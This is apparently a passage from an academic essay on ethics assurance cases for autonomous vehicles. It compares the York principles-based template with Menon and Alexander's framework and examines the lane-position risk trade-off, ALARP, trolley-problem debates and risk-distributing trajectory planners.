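Porter, Habli and two colleagues at the University of York later proposed a template with more moral content. Their paper, *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023), builds the case on four principles from medical ethics. A system should benefit the people it affects (beneficence), cause them no unjustified harm (non-maleficence), respect their autonomy, and distribute its benefits, risks and constraints fairly (justice). Transparency supports all four. Menon and Alexander's principles, by contrast, concern how developers handle their ethics requirements, whatever those are.

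Porter and colleagues cite the 2019 article as an earlier attempt to address various ethical concerns in one argument. (Their citation numbers run one behind their reference list, so the number in the text leads to a different paper.) They class the article as "top-down" because it fixes the argument's structure in advance, and contrast it with work such as Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021), in which the people affected help design the argument. Their own template mixes the two approaches, since they supply the structure but want affected people to help fill it in.

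Under this template, using a system is ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Objections from people who care only about their own advantage do not count as reasonable. The example is an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station. Its developers list the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group, including passengers, pedestrians, residents and human taxi drivers, and then consider whether the overall distribution is fair. No group may bear only risk, and the developers must compensate any group that bears risk but receives very little benefit.

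The taxi company's requirement would probably fail this test. If the taxis are as dangerous to children as human drivers are, children who never ride in them gain nothing from the service, except perhaps cleaner air. The company would have to offer them more, most obviously a safer street. Under Menon and Alexander's template, equal risk would be acceptable if it fitted local norms. The stricter result seems right, because the children have no say and the company profits from using their street.

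Porter and colleagues also handle consent better. They say people near the vehicle should be able to agree to its use or opt out, and where that isn't feasible, a trustworthy regulator may consent on their behalf. To stop the richest participants from dominating the final discussion, they want the most vulnerable groups properly represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to take part. However, their template doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. They acknowledge that methods for measuring many of the relevant benefits and harms don't exist yet, so developers would still have to make contestable judgements.

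### Applications so far

The first real system to go through the York template was Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients, for example after cataract surgery, and was then in use at 12 NHS trusts. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied the template to Dora in four workshops, which they describe in *Ethics in conversation*. Although the team included employees of Dora's developer and creators of the template, they found that individual clinicians had little chance to consent to Dora and might take the blame for its mistakes, and that patients who weren't native English speakers might get worse care. They suggested offering patients a call from a human instead.

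Kaas and colleagues called these results interim and had yet to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators. The exercise suggests that a template can make developers notice problems with their own product, but it doesn't show that they would give up a profitable product because of those problems.

McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, used the York template to compare mixes of driverless electric vehicles that a hypothetical city might buy to replace its diesel buses. Researchers have also built ethics assurance cases for other kinds of AI. *Fair by design* (2024) concerns the fairness of systems that support clinical decisions, and Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, tried their own method on software that shortlists job applicants. A brief search up to December 2026 found no ethics case for a real vehicle using either the York template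 or Menon and Alexander's, and no real application of Menon and Alexander's template to anything else.

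## Choosing who bears more risk on the road

Since nobody seems to have applied the method to a real vehicle, the best test of it is a driving decision that the papers themselves discuss. An AV is travelling between a small car and a truck, and has room in its lane to drift towards either. The philosopher Patrick Lin described this case in 2015, and Menon and Alexander use it in all three papers. Near the small car, the AV's passengers are safer, because a crash with a small car would hurt them less than a crash with a truck. Near the truck, the people in the small car are safer. With invented figures, the trade-off might look like this:

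| Position in the lane | Risk to small car's occupants | Risk to AV's passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the small car | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| In between | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Near the truck | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The figures leave out the truck driver, who is protected by a vehicle weighing several tonnes. Moving from the small car to the truck lowers the total risk from 4 to 3 but doubles the passengers' risk.

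Real figures might not look like this. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, takes a version of the case from a patent awarded to Google's engineers and concludes the opposite, that the AV would maximise net safety by keeping nearer the small car, presumably because that crash would be less severe. Menon and Alexander say that the position near the truck reduces the overall risk to "other road users", a total that leaves out the AV's own passengers. If the passengers' risk near the truck were 4 instead of 2, the total there would be 5 and Goodall would be right. A developer would need crash data to establish which position has the lower total risk before starting on the ethics.

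### Whether ALARP is morally neutral

If the figures in the table are correct, only the position near the truck is ALARP, because it has the lowest total and all three positions cost the same, differing only in software settings. Menon and Alexander wrote in 2017 as if a developer could choose either side of the lane and then justify it, but on these figures a developer who chose the small car's side would fail the legal test, whatever the ethical argument for that choice. A risk profile is used to choose among designs that are already ALARP, and in this case only one design is.

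The problem remains even if ALARP applies to the whole vehicle and not to each manoeuvre, as a developer might argue. Two vehicles that are identical except for their lane position still have different total risks.

This matters for the 2019 article's claim that the framework suits "a range of credible ethical motivations". It suits someone who wants the least total harm. Someone who wants to equalise the risks, or to protect whoever is worst off, would choose the position in between, which the framework rules out because of the extra 0.2. The conflict is sharper for someone who believes that a developer may not move risk onto people without their consent, even to lower the total. Menon and Alexander say that keeping nearer the small car may be typical of human drivers. If human driving is the starting point, ALARP requires a move towards the truck that this ethic forbids, because the move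 imposes an extra unit of risk on the passengers.

In 2017 Menon and Alexander required every risk profile to describe a way of reaching ALARP, so that a developer's ethics could not contradict safety law. They also held that a security benefit can't excuse a higher safety risk, because ALARP takes no account of benefits outside safety. Presumably a gain in fairness couldn't excuse one either. They remarked that consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, is aligned with general safety criteria, but they didn't add that this puts other ethical theories at a disadvantage.

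They could reply that ALARP isn't the only constraint. HSE's ceiling limits the risk to any individual, and the framework assumes compliance with the Human Rights Act. Radiation protection has a similar structure. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's observation that radiation protection requires exposure to be justified, tries to optimise it, and limits each person's dose. With such limits, a developer couldn't reduce the total risk by concentrating it on a few people.

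But these are outer limits, and most driving decisions fall well inside them. Moving a foot or so within a lane is unlikely to bring a passenger's risk near HSE's ceiling. Human rights law might stop a developer from choosing victims by race, but it seems unlikely to forbid an AV to drive slightly nearer a truck. The ban on transferring risk therefore remains incompatible with the method, which is neutral only between designs with about the same total risk. Limiting its neutrality this way may well be good policy, since few people would want a manufacturer to accept extra injuries for the sake of its own moral theory. But it is still a moral commitment, and Menon and Alexander should have listed it with their others.

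### The papers' account of moral theory

They may have overlooked the problem partly because they say so little about the theories their method is meant to serve. The 2017 and 2018 papers give consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics about a paragraph each, and describe deontology as acting on pre-programmed rules without regard to outcomes. That description fits a rule such as "never cross a solid line", but it leaves out theories based on rights. Hansson, for example, holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it under specific conditions. Such a right is about outcomes and their probabilities, and it bears directly on the lane case.

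The treatment of virtue ethics is weaker still. Menon and Alexander present it mainly as self-sacrifice, so that a virtuous AV would sacrifice "itself and its passenger" to reduce harm to someone else. Virtue ethics is about good character and judgement, and self-sacrifice is a small part of that. The example also conflicts with their rule that an AV's choices are its developers' choices. A developer who programs a car to sacrifice its passenger gives up nothing personally, so nobody would normally call that self-sacrifice.

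The 2019 article omits this survey and leaves Kantian ethics and the principle of double effect to future work. Double effect allows someone to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, if the good is large enough, but not as a means to it. It would probably permit the move towards the truck, because the extra distance protects the small car and the passengers' added danger is only a side effect. A strict ban on transferring risk would forbid the same move. A developer who wrote only "we follow deontological principles" in an ethics case would therefore not have told a reviewer whether the vehicle may make it.

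### Trolley cases and everyday risk

Philosophers disagree about whether trolley cases can help fill this gap. Goodall objects that they offer two options with certain results, whereas an AV works with probabilities. Its software might estimate a 90% chance that a pedestrian is ahead, a 70% chance that she will step out, and a 98% chance that the next lane is clear. He prefers risk management, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability. His example comes from another Google patent, in which an AV waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic lights could change lanes to see them. In the patent's sample figures, hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Colliding with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2.

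The arithmetic is transparent, but most of the ethical judgment is in choosing the magnitudes. Somebody decided that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as hitting an oncoming vehicle, and an ethics case would be a sensible place to explain why. Goodall also recommends seven questions from Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether the decision-maker benefits from exposing them. In the lane case, the small car's occupants gain nothing from the AV's journey, while a manufacturer that protects its own passengers by putting those occupants at greater risk may sell more cars. These are reasons to keep away from the small car that don't depend on the total risk.

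Johannes Himmelreich, who wants more attention to everyday driving, raises a problem for the ethics case. Lundgren's *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (2020) reports his argument that trolley cases assume a "top-down" design, in which engineers write rules instead of letting the system learn. Menon and Alexander assume much the same when they ask developers to turn ethical priorities into design requirements. If an AV learned its lane position from recordings of human drivers, it might favour its passengers without any engineer having decided that it should. The developer could still set a requirement and test the vehicle against it, but the case would have to rely more on tests and less on tracing the design.

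In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids identified three differences between trolley cases and the programming of real cars. With real cars, several people make the decision well in advance, moral and legal responsibility matter, and the outcomes are uncertain. An ethics case reflects the first two features better than a trolley case does, because a team writes it before release and records its reasons. Its treatment of uncertainty is only as good as the risk estimates it uses.

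Lundgren goes further and argues that philosophers should spend less time on crashes and more on what safety to require, what "safety" means and how to measure it. His example is roundabouts, which normally have more accidents than ordinary junctions but fewer serious ones. A developer who counts accidents and one who counts serious injuries could disagree about which is safer, so an ethics case has to specify the measure used. Lundgren also thinks it is a mistake to assess a vehicle's decisions separately from the roads around it. In the lane case, considering the roads as well raises the possibility of leaving more space between vehicles or keeping trucks out of some lanes, which might help everyone.

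Waymo's researchers simulated how its driverless cars would have handled past crashes. In *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles*, Lundgren (2024) objects that they compared these cars with old human-driven vehicles, when the policy choice is between future driverless and human-driven vehicles. Newer human-driven cars might avoid some of the same crashes. An ethics case that promises "no more risk than human drivers" should therefore specify which vehicles the human drivers are using.

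Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases. According to Lundgren, he argues that choices with certain outcomes are similar enough to choices under risk for trolley cases to be relevant, and that analysing these cases helps to show what we ought to do. Lundgren replies that exposing people to risk raises its own moral questions, such as whether they have a right not to be exposed, and that engineers need something more before they can use a verdict on an idealised case. His second point seems right, because a developer can't work out from a trolley case how many centimetres a car should leave beside a truck.

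It can still expose a bad principle, and on this point Goodall agrees with Keeling. He imagines an AV that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Under a rule that always minimises harm, the AV would hit the rider with the helmet, which many people would find unfair. Menon and Alexander noticed a milder version of this fault in the position near the truck, which deliberately increases the risk to people because their vehicle is safer. The comparison isn't exact, because the truck's weight also makes it dangerous to others, and its driver loses little. But if the AV drifted towards any car with a good safety rating, people who had paid for better protection could fairly complain.

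Lawlor (2022) uses trolley cases differently. He takes the trolley problem to be the task of explaining why our intuitions differ between cases that look alike, such as why an automated vehicle shouldn't swerve even if we should divert the trolley. A developer who treats a swerve differently from a gradual drift would need a similar explanation. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recommends combining several methods and thinks the comparison with trolley cases is useful even when it only shows the differences. For an ethics case, this suggests trying a proposed risk profile on a set of hard cases before anyone builds to it, and relying on crash data and road tests for the rest.

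### Planning software that distributes risk

Some engineers have put the distribution of risk directly into the software that steers the car. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path, as the probability of a collision times the expected harm. The harm estimate uses factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact, and ignores age and sex. The planner excludes any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless nothing better is available. It then selects the path with the lowest cost, counting comfort and progress as well as risk. In simplified notation, the cost for risk is

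*b*(*B* − *D*) + *eE* + *mM*.

*B* is the average risk to road users and *E* is the average gap between the risks of any two of them. *M* depends on the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. *D* is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The weights *b*, *e* and *m* determine how much each consideration counts. (The printed equation repeats *B* where the explanation calls for *D*.)

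In the lane case, the planner's choice depends on the weights. If we ignore *D* and *M* and set *b* and *e* to 1, the weighted sum is 2 + 2 = 4 near the small car, 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 near the truck, and 1.6 + 0 = 1.6 in between. The planner would select the middle position because its sum is lowest, but that position has a higher total risk than the one near the truck and so isn't ALARP. The planner would make the same choice whenever *e* was more than a tenth of *b*. A British developer who gave equality a weight even slightly above that could find the ethical planner in conflict with safety law.

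In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared the planner, with equal weights, to a selfish planner that minimised only the AV's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the AV's own were similar under both planners, while those for pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under the ethical one. But in the simulated accidents, the total harm to people outside the AV was about the same with either planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy between risk and harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The tests left out the discount for responsibility because the other road users in the simulation didn't react to the AV.

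Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the AV's point of view. An overtaking AV may clearly see a slower car while in that driver's blind spot, so a manoeuvre that the AV's software rates as safe may be riskier for the other driver. Their own planner also estimates how well other road users can predict the AV's movements, and minimises the average of the AV's risk and everyone else's, which they call collective risk. In 683 simulated scenarios of merging, junctions and motorway driving, the AV took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than under a selfish planner, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A purely altruistic planner, which ignored the AV's own risk, had the highest total risk because it put the AV in so much danger.

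These percentages measure a modelled cost, not injuries. The other vehicles again didn't react, and the team set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the AV. Still, as with the move towards the truck, the passengers lose a little and others gain more. On the invented figures, minimising the average would put the car near the truck, so two planners designed to be ethical would choose different positions.

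An ethics case would require a developer to explain that difference. In 2019 Menon and Alexander complained that existing work on machine ethics had no general way to specify ethical principles, document how they became behaviour, or justify the claim that the vehicle follows them. A cost formula specifies principles well, because a reviewer can see exactly how much weight it gives equality. It doesn't show why equality should have that weight, or whether a harm model fitted to American crash records is accurate on British roads. The developer would have to justify the weight and the model's accuracy, and monitor the vehicle after release in case the estimates were wrong.

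The ethics case wouldn't choose the weights either. Geisslinger and colleagues leave them to a social consensus that doesn't yet exist, and also suggest that users might have some choice. Passengers who could set their own weights would have an obvious reason to favour themselves. Menon and Alexander's check against local norms could rule out the most selfish settings, and ALARP would exclude any that raised total risk for no saving, but several defensible settings might remain.

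### Responses to the papers

Most of these arguments are relevant to Menon and Alexander's proposal but don't respond to it. Goodall's two papers and Nyholm and Smids's article appeared before the first paper on the ethics case, and Menon and Alexander drew on Goodall. Geisslinger and colleagues don't cite Menon and Alexander. Koopman and Widen's criticism of net-risk measures supports one of Menon and Alexander's main concerns, but it is a separate argument that doesn't assess their template.

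The clearest direct response is from Porter and colleagues, who also work in safety assurance and at Alexander's university. A search up to December 2026 found no direct reply from anyone writing on the trolley problem or machine ethics, so the objection about ALARP and the transfer of risk appears to be unanswered because nobody has raised it in print.
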